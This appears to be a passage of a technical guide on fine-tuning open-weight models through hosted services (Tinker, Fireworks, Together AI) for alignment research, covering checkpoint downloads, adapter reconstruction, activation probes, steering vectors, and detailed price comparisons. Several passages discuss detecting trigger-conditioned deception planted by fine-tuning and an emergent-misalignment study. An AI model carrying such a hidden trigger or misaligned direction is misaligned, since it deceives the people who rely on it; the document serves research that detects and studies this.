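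The optimizer state matters to a group that wants to continue training with its own software, though it isn't needed to inspect a model. Adam divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. If it restarts without the saved state, both averages on the first step come from a single gradient g, so the ratio is g/√(g²), which is +1 or −1. Every parameter then moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. Raising the learning rate gradually from zero makes the first updates smaller, but the continued run will still differ from one that never stopped.

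A Tinker checkpoint has no expiry date unless the user sets one. According to Thinking Machines' *What's new*, the free storage plan covers 100 GB or 100 checkpoints per organization, whichever comes first, and a paid plan covers more. At 306 MB each, a hundred LoRA checkpoints fill only 31 GB, so a LoRA experiment will reach the checkpoint limit first. The session then saves one last checkpoint and stops, which can interrupt an overnight run.

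Fireworks requires an extra step to get a model out. On its shared machines, training checkpoints include the optimizer state, but only the trainer can load them. The user must instead save a sampler checkpoint and "promote" it, which turns it into an ordinary LoRA model in the user's account. Fireworks' *firectl model download* gives the command for copying a model to the user's disk, and *Merging LoRA adapters with base models* uses the same command for adapters. Neither mentions a restriction by plan or by model. The sampler checkpoint's name may have at most 17 characters, but Fireworks checks the length only at promotion, after training is over. If the name is too long, the user can load a training checkpoint into a new session and save it again under a shorter name.

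A researcher who wants full weights from the middle of a full-parameter run on Fireworks' dedicated machines has to request complete snapshots in the code. Otherwise, only the first and last states may be available for download. A complete snapshot of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB. To refresh the sampler quickly, the software usually sends a delta instead, which records the bits that differ from an earlier snapshot and is about ten times smaller. Fireworks does not allow promotion of a full-parameter delta. According to Fireworks' *Checkpoints and Resume*, the periodic saves in its ready-made recipes store only the state for resuming and are off by default.

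Together AI's job service has the simplest arrangement. After a LoRA job, users can download the merged model (the default), the adapter alone, or the trainer's raw output. After a full-parameter job, they can download only the raw output. The files come in a compressed archive and load in standard software once unpacked. Users can also request a checkpoint from an intermediate step, but specifying the step overrides the choice between merged model and adapter. It would be wise to check what arrives before planning to store many checkpoints, since fifty merged copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 800 GB. For its training-loop API, the company promises downloads in standard formats but gives no further detail.

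| | Tinker | Fireworks, shared | Fireworks, dedicated | Together AI, job service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Yes | Yes, after promotion | Yes, after promotion | Yes |
| Merged model | The user merges it | The user merges it | The user merges it | Yes, by default |
| Full-parameter weights | Not trained | Not trained | After promotion of a complete snapshot | Yes, as raw output |
| Optimizer state | For resuming on Tinker | For resuming on Fireworks, about 30 days | For resuming on Fireworks | No documented download |

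The owner of a Tinker run can also share a checkpoint without downloading it first. If the owner publishes the checkpoint, any Tinker user can load it from its path. The owner can instead upload the adapter to Hugging Face with one command, which also suits an outside team that wants to audit the model on its own machines.

### Rebuilding the trained model

Training leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and produces two new matrices, B and A. Anyone who has these and the public W can compute W + (α/r)BA and so reproduce the function that the provider sampled from, including its activations. In the format used by PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, the download consists of one file with the matrices and another with the base model's name, r and α. In Thinking Machines' example, a rank-16 adapter for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B takes 146 MB, compared with 8 GB for the model.

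The factor α/r is worth checking if a researcher handles the matrices directly. In this example α is 32 and r is 16, so the factor is 2, and code that adds BA without it applies only half of the learned update. At Tinker's default rank of 32 the factor is 1, so the same mistake has no effect and can go unnoticed until someone changes the rank.

A wrong base model is harder to spot. If the researcher loads W + E, where E is the difference between two versions, the result is W + E + (α/r)BA, a model that nobody trained. The merging software raises an error when matrix shapes do not fit, which usually won't catch this mistake because two versions of one model usually have identical shapes. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, each with 552 billion parameters, as well as Qwen3.5-9B and its Base version, which has had no chat training.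 In each pair, an adapter trained on one model would probably attach to the other without an error. The configuration file in Thinking Machines' example gives the base model's name but not its Hugging Face revision, so the researcher should record the revision when the run starts.

Rounding causes smaller errors. Most open-weight models store their weights in bfloat16, a two-byte format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.05, neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.00024 apart. If training changed such a weight by 0.0001, merging in bfloat16 rounds it back to its original value. A change of 0.0002 becomes 0.00024. Over thousands of weights these errors partly cancel, and a merged model usually behaves much like the base model with a separate adapter. But comparing activations before and after a light fine-tune means looking for small differences, so it is better to keep the adapter separate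 and have the machine compute B(Ax) on its own before adding it to Wx. Merging at four bytes per weight also works. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* has an option for this, though its default method keeps the base model's format.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to numerical differences because, as Fireworks AI points out, even a small one can change which experts process a token. Loading such a model in a four-bit format to save memory may be fine for reading its answers, but it is riskier when making claims about what happens in a particular layer.

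The chat template also matters. It turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking and whether the model should reason before answering. Thinking Machines' tutorial trains Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning switched off, but the model reasons by default and the two adapter files contain no template. A researcher who loads the adapter and uses the default prompt format therefore gives the model sequences unlike those it trained on. Probes often read the last token before the answer, which would be different here. The researcher may not notice the mismatch, because the answers can still look sensible.

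Comparing log-probabilities from training with those from the rebuilt model catches most of these mistakes. The user's code already receives the sampler's log-probabilities during training and can save some of them with the exact token IDs. The researcher later runs those token IDs through the rebuilt model. Small differences are normal, but large ones mean something about the base model, the adapter or its scale is wrong. This test doesn't cover the template, which the researcher can check by formatting one of the original conversations again and comparing the token IDs.

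### Training at the provider, inspecting on a rented GPU

The practical way to get activations is to train on the hosted service, download the adapter, and then rent a GPU for as long as it takes to read them. *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a page of Stanford's RCpedia, recommends that Stanford's researchers do something similar, training at Together AI and copying the adapter elsewhere for use. On the rented machine, the researcher attaches the adapter to the base model and runs the texts being studied through it. Short functions called hooks copy the vectors at the chosen layers as the model computes them.

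A single copy of the weights is enough for a comparison before and after training, because PEFT can switch the adapter off. The researcher runs the same tokens twice and subtracts:

Δh = h_trained − h_original

Here h is the activation at a given layer and token. If the training data taught the model to deceive only when a certain phrase appears, Δh should be larger or point in a different direction on texts with that phrase. Both runs must use the same tokens, because if each model writes its own answer, part of the difference comes from the different words.

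Probes work as they would on any local model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function and h is a vector of the model's activations. The researcher fits w and b to labeled examples. A probe fitted to the original model may fail on the trained one, either because the information is gone or because it is now encoded along a different direction. Fitting a second probe to the trained model distinguishes the two cases.

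A steering vector changes the model's behavior while it runs. The simplest kind is the mean activation on one set of texts minus the mean on another. Adding a multiple of it to h at one layer makes the model's output more like the first set. Researchers can also remove a direction from h. If a behavior then disappears, that is better evidence that the direction matters than a probe's accuracy is. Both interventions need a machine where researchers can run their own code between two layers. They can also run the latent attacks described earlier on that machine, so they can test a model trained on the service against those attacks even though they could not train it against them there.

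Sparse autoencoders need the most data. They are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The usual training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of direction i, and λ sets the price of using many directions at once. For popular models, other groups have often published autoencoders already. These learned from the original model, so a researcher has to check that the reconstruction error does not rise sharply on the fine-tuned one. A high error would mean that training added something the old directions cannot express.

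*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, is an example of a study that needed both activations and adapter weights. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as harmful medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated questions. The team produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine LoRA adapters of rank 1. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction from other fine-tuned models, including some with larger adapters and different training data, largely eliminated the bad behavior. They also examined the adapters themselves. At rank 1, A is a single row, so Ax is one number, which measures how strongly the adapter acts on a given token. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two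 to misalignment in the subject of the training data.

All of that analysis needs only the finished adapters, so a group could do it after downloading them. The training might be harder to reproduce on a hosted service. The study's adapters cover a few chosen matrices, whereas the adapter in Thinking Machines' tutorial covers thirteen kinds. A group planning similar work would need to check first whether the provider lets it choose which layers get adapters.

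### What checkpoints recover from the run itself

The final adapter doesn't show what happened during training. The trainer's activations at step 100 depend on the weights at that step and the tokens in that batch, so a researcher who saved both can recompute the activations later on a rented GPU, with small numerical differences. The researcher can also recompute the gradient, given the loss and enough memory for a backward pass. A group therefore mainly loses the ability to inspect these values during the run.

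A researcher can save checkpoints sparsely and still date a change quite precisely by retraining the interval in which it appeared. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps has a checkpoint every 20 steps, and a probe finds no sign of deception at step 340 but a clear one at step 360. The researcher can return to step 340, restore the optimizer state, and train those 20 steps again, saving a checkpoint after each step. That takes 70 checkpoints instead of 1,000, which is within Tinker's free limit. The second pass will show the same transition only if it follows the first closely, which it probably will with the same supervised data in the same order. In reinforcement learning, the model samples new rollouts and the change may come earlier or later, so it is better to save the original rollouts and train on them again.

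Checkpoints also allow coarse interventions. A researcher can stop a run, inspect the model, and continue training from the same state twice, once with the old data and once with new data. To edit the weights by hand and then train further, the researcher would need to upload the edited adapter. Thinking Machines provides no way to do this, and Tinker's documented loading calls take the path of a checkpoint already on Tinker. Fireworks may allow it, since its recipes include a setting for starting from an existing adapter.

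Researchers can use activations to influence a hosted run in progress, as long as no gradient has to pass through them. At each step, the researcher downloads the current adapter to a rented GPU and runs the new rollouts through the model there. A probe on the activations scores the rollouts, and the score goes into the advantages like any other reward. A rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 176 MB at two bytes per parameter and takes 14 seconds to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Refreshing the local copy only every ten steps would reduce the waiting but make the probe scores slightly outdated. The rented GPU has to run for as long as the training does, however, and for a model this small it could probably do the LoRA training as well.

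### How much memory and disk space inspection takes

The table below shows how much space the weights alone take at two bytes per parameter. The last column gives the number of 80 GB H100s needed to hold them, not counting the memory needed for computation.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | H100s for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 |
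| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 1,188 GB | 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 |

Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. It still needs all its experts in memory, because the next token may use any of them. In practice a group would rent two machines with eight H100s each, which leaves 92 GB for everything besides the weights. Copying the base weights to them takes over two and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and the group is usually already paying for the machines during that time.

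Hosted training therefore saves the least hardware for the largest models. A group that has to hold all of Inkling 2 Small in memory to inspect it has already rented most of the hardware it would need to train an adapter. Using a hosted service still shortens the rental, perhaps from a week for reinforcement learning to an afternoon for inspection, and spares the group from setting up distributed training software, which is substantial work for a model of this size. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both stages fit on one GPU, so the reasons to use a hosted service are convenience and price.

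Disk space depends on how much the researcher keeps. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with vectors of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

36 × 4,096 × 2 = 294,912 bytes

and a million tokens take about 295 GB. Keeping the original model's activations as well doubles this. Few experiments need all of it. A probe that reads one layer needs 8.2 GB for the same million tokens, and one that reads all layers but only the last token of each of 10,000 prompts needs 2.9 GB. Training a sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens from one layer would fill 4.1 TB, so researchers often compute activations in batches, train on them at once, and discard them.

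### Services that return activations

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs open-weight models on shared GPUs so that researchers can study their internals remotely. The project is led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use NNsight, a Python library, to write a short program that specifies the points in the model to read or change. NDIF runs the program during the model's computation and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. The user's code can therefore run between two layers, which the training services' custom-loss calls don't allow.

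NDIF's shared models are usually the public versions, without users' adapters. In principle, an intervention can apply an adapter by reading the input x to each adapted matrix and adding (α/r)B(Ax) to the output. Adapting all seven matrices in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers takes 252 additions, and A and B must be sent with the program. A rank-1 adapter on a few layers would be easy to send, but for a rank-32 adapter on every layer, renting a GPU for an hour is probably less trouble.

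NDIF is more attractive for models that are too large for a group to run on rented machines, but it keeps only some models running, and which ones changes over time. A group that wants to train on Tinker and inspect on NDIF needs a base model that both services offer, so it should check NDIF's status page before training starts.

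## What the price lists imply for three experiments

With a hosted service, a research group pays for each experiment instead of buying GPUs. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens costs $1.32 on Tinker, less than the group would spend on electricity and staff time getting its own machine ready. A long reinforcement learning run on a 27-billion-parameter model costs about $4,460 there, more than ten times what it would cost on rented GPUs that never sit idle. Most of the difference comes from the choice of model, the amount of sampling, and how much of the time a rented GPU would be working.

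### Charging by the token and by the hour

Tinker has three main rates. Prefill applies to prompt tokens that the sampler reads, sample to tokens that it generates, and train to tokens that the trainer processes. A prompt that the sampler has recently read costs less the next time, at the cached prefill rate. In November 2026, Thinking Machines charged the following, in dollars per million tokens:

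| Model | Prefill | Cached prefill | Sample | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.195 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6975 | 0.1395 | 5.595 | 4.103 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

At the standard context length, Inkling 2 Small costs less than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen even though it has 594 billion parameters, because Thinking Machines prices mixture-of-experts models by the parameters they use for each token, in this case 17 billion. The long-context version costs twice as much to train and the same to sample, so a researcher with short examples is better off with the standard version.

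Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training* describes the same three charges for the company's shared machines. Together AI's job service instead charges a single rate per token, counting the dataset's tokens once for each pass and adding any validation tokens. In late November 2026, according to Together AI's *Pricing*, supervised fine-tuning cost $0.34 per million tokens for models of up to 9 billion parameters and $1.05 for Qwen3.8-27B. Most jobs on models of these sizes have a minimum charge of $4.

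Together AI's training-loop API and Fireworks AI's dedicated option charge for time instead. The table compares their November 2026 rates, in dollars per GPU-hour, with Together AI's price for an on-demand GPU on which the customer installs all the training software.

| GPU | Memory | Bare GPU, Together AI | Training-loop API, Together AI | Dedicated training, Fireworks AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
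| H100 | 80 GB | 3.99 | – | 8.00 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 5.99 | – | 8.00 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9.29 | 11.00 | 13.00 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 11.49 | – | 15.00 |

Together AI's managed B200 costs only 18% more than a bare one, and a promotion cuts the price to $9 until December 14, 2026, which is less than the bare GPU costs. Together AI charges by the minute once the machines are ready, and does not charge for queueing, startup or shutdown. Machines that a user forgets to release stop after an hour without activity. Fireworks AI also charges by time for the trainer and the sampler's deployment, so users pay for both during a reinforcement learning run.

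### Fifty small fine-tuning runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on bad medical advice makes a model misbehave on other subjects. The dataset has 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, so one pass over it processes 3 million tokens:

Qwen3-8B: 3 × $0.44 = $1.32

Qwen3.8-27B: 3 × $4.103 = $12.31

One run is weak evidence, since the result may depend on the random seed. Ten seeds for each of five versions of the dataset make 50 runs, which cost $66 on the smaller model and $615 on the larger one.

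For the larger model, the job service is much cheaper. A run comes to $3.15 at $1.05 per million tokens, but Together AI charges a $4 minimum, so 50 runs cost $200. The minimum also makes extra passes over the data nearly free on a small model. Four passes on Qwen3.5-9B process 12 million tokens and cost $4.08, 8 cents more than a single pass. On Tinker, where that model's training rate is $1.463 per million tokens, one pass costs $4.39 and four cost $17.56.

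Together AI lists a second set of rates about 10% higher, apparently for full-parameter training. The rate for models of up to 9 billion parameters is $0.38, so one pass over this dataset again costs the $4 minimum. A group worried that LoRA has affected its result can repeat the run with full-parameter training at that price.

Turning off packing, which normally combines several short examples into each training sequence, can undo these savings. If the user does this, perhaps to keep unrelated examples apart, Together AI bills every example at the maximum sequence length. With a maximum of 8,192 tokens, the 6,000 examples count as 49 million tokens, and the price of one run on the 27-billion-parameter model rises from $4 to about $52. The company shows a price estimate before the job starts, so the user can catch the increase then.

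### One reinforcement learning run

The second experiment trains a model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps. Each step samples 8 responses to each of 128 prompts, which makes 204,800 rollouts over the run. With 500 prompt tokens and 2,000 sampled tokens per rollout, the sampler processes 102.4 million prompt tokens and generates 409.6 million response tokens. The trainer processes both, so Tinker's training rate applies to all 512 million tokens.

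| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | $20 | $71 | $31 |
| Sample | $246 | $2,292 | $410 |
| Train | $225 | $2,101 | $768 |
| Total | $491 | $4,464 | $1,208 |

The cache discount saves little here. If the sampler reads each prompt once at the full rate and seven times at the cached rate, the bill falls by $14 on Qwen3-8B and $24 on Inkling 2 Small.

Caching matters much more for agents, which reread a growing history at every turn. Take a 20-turn episode that starts with a 500-token prompt. In each turn, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns another 500. The sampler reads 200,000 prompt tokens in total, although the finished episode contains only about 20,000 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the episode costs 5.4 cents without caching and 2.6 cents if every token already read comes from the cache.

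Cost also rises with response length. If responses grow from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens during training, as often happens when a model learns to reason at greater length, each step costs almost twice as much, so it is worth setting a length limit before leaving such a run unattended.

Whether Tinker or Fireworks' shared service is cheaper depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, this experiment would cost about $3,800 on Tinker and $7,900 on Fireworks. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would cost about $27,200 on Tinker but $18,000 on Fireworks, at the rates in Fireworks AI's documentation. With Qwen3.8-27B, the two services' costs differ by less than 3%.

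### The same run with a custom loss

Now suppose the researcher needs a loss that Tinker does not offer by name. As Thinking Machines explains, the client then makes a forward call followed by a `forward_backward` call on the same tokens. According to the price list, the training rate also applies to forward-only passes that a training client requests. Together, these two statements imply that the training charge doubles:

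Qwen3-8B: $491 + $225 = $716

Qwen3.8-27B: $4,464 + $2,101 = $6,565

Inkling 2 Small: $1,208 + $768 = $1,976

The bill rises by 46% on Qwen3-8B and by 64% on Inkling 2 Small. The doubling is an inference, since Thinking Machines does not give a price for custom losses. A researcher can check it cheaply by running a custom loss on a few million tokens and looking at the charge.

If the inference is right, the customer pays twice as much for training while the provider does only about 1.5 times as much computation. This is another reason to use a built-in loss with precomputed weights where possible. The extra cost is trivial for the fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3-8B, where each run rises from $1.32 to $2.64.

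Fireworks says its training charge covers tokens that pass through `forward_backward`. Taken literally, that wording would make the extra forward pass free, but a group should test this before budgeting on that basis.

The cost of penalizing drift from the original model also depends on how the user gets that model's log-probabilities, which are needed for all 512 million tokens. On Qwen3-8B, a forward pass through a training client would add another $225. If the sampler instead reads the finished rollouts as prompts and returns their log-probabilities, the prefill rate should apply, for a total of about $100.

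### When a rented GPU costs less

The cost per token on a rented GPU depends on how much of the paid time it spends working. Let c be the hourly price, v the number of tokens (in millions) that the GPU processes per hour at full speed, and u the fraction of paid time during which it works. A million tokens then cost c/(uv). This equals the hosted price p when

u = c/(vp)

If the group can keep the GPU busier than this, renting is cheaper.

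In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post for the GPU rental company Beam, Huynh (2026) estimates that one A100, an older data-centre GPU, trains a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model at 14 million tokens per hour. At Beam's price of $1.30 per hour, that costs about $0.09 per million tokens. He calls the estimate conservative, but it may be optimistic for a group's first training script. LoRA training takes about four arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this speed requires 124 trillion operations per second, or 40% of the A100's theoretical peak, which well-tuned software can reach.

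Huynh also puts the break-even point at 40–50% utilization, but his own figures give a lower one. With Tinker's price at the time, $0.40, the formula gives 1.30/(14 × 0.40) = 23%. The higher figure might include an allowance for labor, though he does not say so. It is odd that a company that rents out GPUs would understate the case for renting them.

An H100's peak speed is about three times the A100's, which suggests 44 million training tokens per hour for an 8-billion-parameter model. The table below uses that figure and 25 million sampled tokens per hour. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it uses 10 million training tokens and 9 million sampled tokens per GPU per hour. These are rough estimates, and a group should time its own software before relying on them. The rental price is Together AI's $3.99.

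| Experiment | Tinker | H100s, always busy | H100s, busy 40% of the time | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fine-tuning runs, Qwen3-8B | $66 | $14 | $34 | 21% |
| 50 fine-tuning runs, Qwen3.8-27B | $615 | $60 | $150 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B | $491 | $112 | $280 | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B | $4,464 | $386 | $965 | 9% |
| Custom loss, Qwen3-8B | $716 | $112 | $280 | 16% |
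| Custom loss, Qwen3.8-27B | $6,565 | $386 | $965 | 6% |

The custom loss adds nothing to the rental cost because it runs inside the group's own trainer and needs no second pass.

Forty percent is a reasonable guess for reinforcement learning. Fireworks AI notes that generating rollouts takes much of the time, and that a few very long responses can leave the other GPUs idle. Programs that alternate strictly between sampling and training waste even more time.

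Including labor changes the result for the small model. Suppose setting up the software takes two working days at $50 an hour, or $800. On Qwen3-8B, renting saves $211 per reinforcement learning run, so the group recovers the $800 during its fourth run. Renting saves only $32 on the whole set of 50 fine-tuning runs, so the group would have to repeat the set 25 times to recover the setup cost. On Qwen3.8-27B, one reinforcement learning run saves about $3,500, more than four times the setup cost. Renting therefore makes the most sense for a medium-sized dense model, which fits on one or two GPUs but costs a lot per token on Tinker.

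Tinker is cheaper for short bursts of work. A researcher who spends four hours debugging a training loop with 20 small tests of 100,000 tokens each would pay $0.88 to train Qwen3-8B on Tinker, or $16 to rent an H100 that would be idle almost the whole time. Even one complete fine-tuning run is cheaper on Tinker, at $1.32. The H100 needs only about 4 minutes for the training, but another half hour to start the machine and load the model brings the rental to $2.26.

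Inkling 2 Small is different because its weights take 1,188 GB. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory in total and cost $74 per hour. Tinker, where many customers share the cost of the machines, charges $1,208 for the run, which would rent the B200s for about 16 hours. Downloading the weights would take more than two and a half of those hours and cost nearly $200. The sampler and trainer would then need to process 922 million tokens in the remaining time, or about 19,000 per second, and the group could make no serious mistakes. One day of debugging on these machines costs $1,784, more than the whole hosted run.

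For long series of experiments, a group can reserve machines in advance. At Together AI's rate of $3.69 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost $21,254 for 30 days. That would buy 43 of the Qwen3-8B reinforcement learning runs on Tinker, or fewer than 5 of the Qwen3.8-27B runs. At 40% utilization, the reserved H100s could complete about 82 of the Qwen3-8B runs or 24 of the Qwen3.8-27B runs. Together AI charges upfront and doesn't refund unused time, so a group should have its code working before it reserves. Preemptible H100s, which Together AI can take back at any time, cost $2.00 per GPU-hour and suit runs that save checkpoints often.

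Hosted training billed by the hour falls in between. This estimate assumes that Together AI's training-loop API runs an 8-billion-parameter model on two B200s, one for sampling and one for training, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If the two take turns, the reinforcement learning run takes about 12 hours and costs $268. If they work at the same time, with the trainer one step behind the sampler, it takes about 7 hours and costs $157. The delay changes the algorithm slightly. Researchers who want to avoid that could instead run two separate experiments on the same reservation, so that one samples while the other trains. Each would then cost about $157 at best.

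On Fireworks' dedicated H100s, the same run would cost about $450, close to Tinker's price, if only one of the two GPUs ran at a time. Fireworks warns that its estimates for dedicated training assume fully occupied GPUs, and that loading the model, writing checkpoints and idle time add to the bill.

### Evaluation, judges, storage and inspection

In a fine-tuning study, training often costs less than sampling from the trained models. Suppose each of the 50 models answers 200 test questions 20 times, at 500 tokens per answer, for a total of 2 million sampled tokens per model. On Qwen3-8B, the sampling costs $1.20 per model, almost as much as the training. On Qwen3.8-27B, it costs $11.19 per model, or about $560 for all 50.

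Qwen3.8-27B also reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the evaluation costs $2,800, more than four times as much as the training. Fewer answers per question may be enough, and the researcher can calculate this before spending the money.

An ordinary inference service may be cheaper than the training service for sampling the untrained model. Together AI charges $0.25 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, while Tinker charges $0.807. But using different software for the baseline could introduce small differences, so a careful comparison would sample the trained and untrained models on the same service.

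Many alignment experiments use another model to score answers. For the reinforcement learning run, a judge might read 2,800 tokens per rollout, including its instructions, and write 200. With gpt-oss-120B at Together AI, 204,800 judgments cost about $111. With GLM-5.3, a much larger model, the same judgments cost $983, twice as much as training Qwen3-8B. Fireworks AI charges half price for requests that can wait, which is useful for final evaluations but not for rewards needed in the next training step.

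Rewards that run code are cheaper. If each rollout's software tests need one virtual processor and two gibibytes of memory for ten seconds, testing adds about $42 to the cost of the whole run at Together AI's rates for isolated environments.

Storing checkpoints costs little on any of the services. Thinking Machines charges $0.10 per gigabyte per month beyond Tinker's free allowance. If the 50 fine-tuning runs save three checkpoints each, they exceed the limit of 100 checkpoints, but at 306 MB per checkpoint the paid plan costs less than $5 a month. Fireworks includes checkpoint storage at no charge. Storing activations costs more. The 4.1 terabytes needed for a sparse autoencoder's training data would cost about $610 a month on Together AI's shared filesystem, at $0.16 per gibibyte per month.

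Renting one H100 to read activations from either Qwen model adds $32 for a working day. Inkling 2 Small takes sixteen H100s, which cost $319 for a five-hour afternoon, so four such afternoons would cost about as much as the reinforcement learning run.

### Grants and free credits

In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). Suggested topics include emergent misalignment, reward hacking, detecting hazardous training data, and safeguards that survive further fine-tuning. At November's prices, $50,000 would pay for about 100 of the reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B, 41 on Inkling 2 Small, or 11 on Qwen3.8-27B.

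Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), unused credits expire after 12 months, and the grant cannot pay university overhead. Grantees must get the company's written approval before they publish any work that uses its materials or refers to it. This probably covers most papers, since a methods section would normally name Tinker. A group that used a grant to find a safety problem in one of the company's own Inkling models would need the company's permission to publish the finding. The grant terms do not bind researchers who pay for Tinker themselves, which may be the better choice for a project that costs a few hundred dollars.

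Thinking Machines Lab had already announced smaller grants about a month after Tinker's launch, with research grants starting at $5,000 and teaching grants of $250 in credits per student. It accepts applications at any time and aims to reply within a week. Duke Computer Science's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a natural language processing course that received a teaching grant. Huynh reports that new Tinker users also get $150 in free credits, enough to train Qwen3-8B on this dataset more than 100 times.

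Together AI's help for students is more limited. Its *Research credits program request* describes an invitation-only program that gives a few hundred dollars to students doing research outside their classes. Fireworks AI lets anyone train Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, for free until December 7, 2026. At normal rates, the reinforcement learning experiment would cost about $5,200 on that model, though per-account limits may slow a run of this size.

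### How prices have changed

Tinker was free when it launched on October 1, 2025. eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reported at the time that charges would follow within weeks, and Thinking Machines introduced them in November, according to Huynh. skills.sh's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator* has a copy of the official rates from January 5, 2026. Qwen3-8B then cost $0.13 for prefill, $0.40 for sampling and $0.40 for training, so the reinforcement learning run would have cost $382.

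On July 12, Huynh reported that most prices would rise five days later, by about 50% for prefill and sampling and 10% for training. He wrote that Thinking Machines attributed the increase to the rising cost of compute. The official November list supports his account, as its rates for Qwen3-8B are exactly 50% and 10% higher than January's. The increase added 12 cents to the price of the fine-tuning run and $109 to that of the reinforcement learning run. Some models' rates rose by more, such as the sampling rate for GPT-OSS-120B, which went from $0.44 to $0.84.

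Thinking Machines has since lowered some prices. Sampling from Qwen3.5-9B cost $1.995 per million tokens after the July increase and $0.807 in November. In October, the company said that more efficient software had allowed it to reduce prices. The cuts have been uneven, and sampling from Qwen3.5-4B now costs $1.005, more than from the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

Very small pilot experiments have become more expensive because the smallest models are no longer offered. In January, a researcher could test an idea on Llama-3.2-1B at $0.09 per million training tokens. In November, the cheapest dense model was Qwen3-8B, at $0.44. The difference is only a few dollars for most projects, but a student who wants to try hundreds of variations will notice it.

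The other providers have raised some prices too. Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026) lists Fireworks' July rates as $7 per hour for an H100, $10 for a B200 and $12 for a B300. By November they were $8, $13 and $15. An older documentation page, Together AI's *Pricing*, lists no minimum price for fine-tuning jobs, so the $4 charge was added later. A study may take a year from the first pilot to the last experiment a reviewer requests, so its budget should leave room for a price increase of a third or more.

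### What a list price leaves out

The listed prices do not account for waiting time. Together AI's *Fine-tuning FAQs* says that jobs usually wait less than an hour, but does not guarantee this. Thinking Machines Lab says Tinker now shifts capacity between models as demand changes, which lets users send tens of thousands of requests at once without queueing, but it publishes no waiting times. On Fireworks' shared machines, an account can have eight active runs by default. If each fine-tuning run took an hour, the 50 runs would take seven hours in batches of eight, and other limits might further reduce the number that can run at once.

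Failed runs can cost more than successful ones. A customer who pays by the token pays for everything a broken script processes before someone stops it. A reinforcement learning run on Qwen3.8-27B that collapses halfway through wastes about $2,200. Together AI's job service refunds the whole charge when a job fails, even if the customer's invalid data caused the failure, but a customer who cancels a job pays for the steps it completed.

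A user may also have to pay twice for the same steps if a run is interrupted. Fireworks does not save progress automatically on its shared machines, and if the trainer unloads a run, the user loses everything since the last checkpoint. Saving the training state every 20 steps limits the loss in the 200-step experiment to a tenth of the run, or about $460 on Qwen3.8-27B.

Staff time is the hardest cost to estimate. Someone has to maintain the drivers, distributed software and storage on rented machines, and an experienced engineer may do in an hour what takes a doctoral student a week. Hosted services remove most of that work, but the researcher still has to work out why a reward has stopped rising. Huynh says that Tinker did not break down charges by run, so someone also has to record the tokens each experiment uses. Without that record, a group sharing one account will struggle to tell how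 much each experiment cost.

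## Controlled comparisons: does training only an adapter change an alignment result?

Tinker trains only adapters, which can change an alignment result. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave about ten times as many misaligned answers to unrelated questions when only an adapter was trained as when all parameters were. When the training data was bad medical advice, full-parameter training also misaligned the model. In work on unlearning and safety training, adapters usually do less damage to a model's other abilities, so a method tested on a hosted service may seem less damaging than it would with full-parameter training.

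### The 2025 claim that LoRA matches full training

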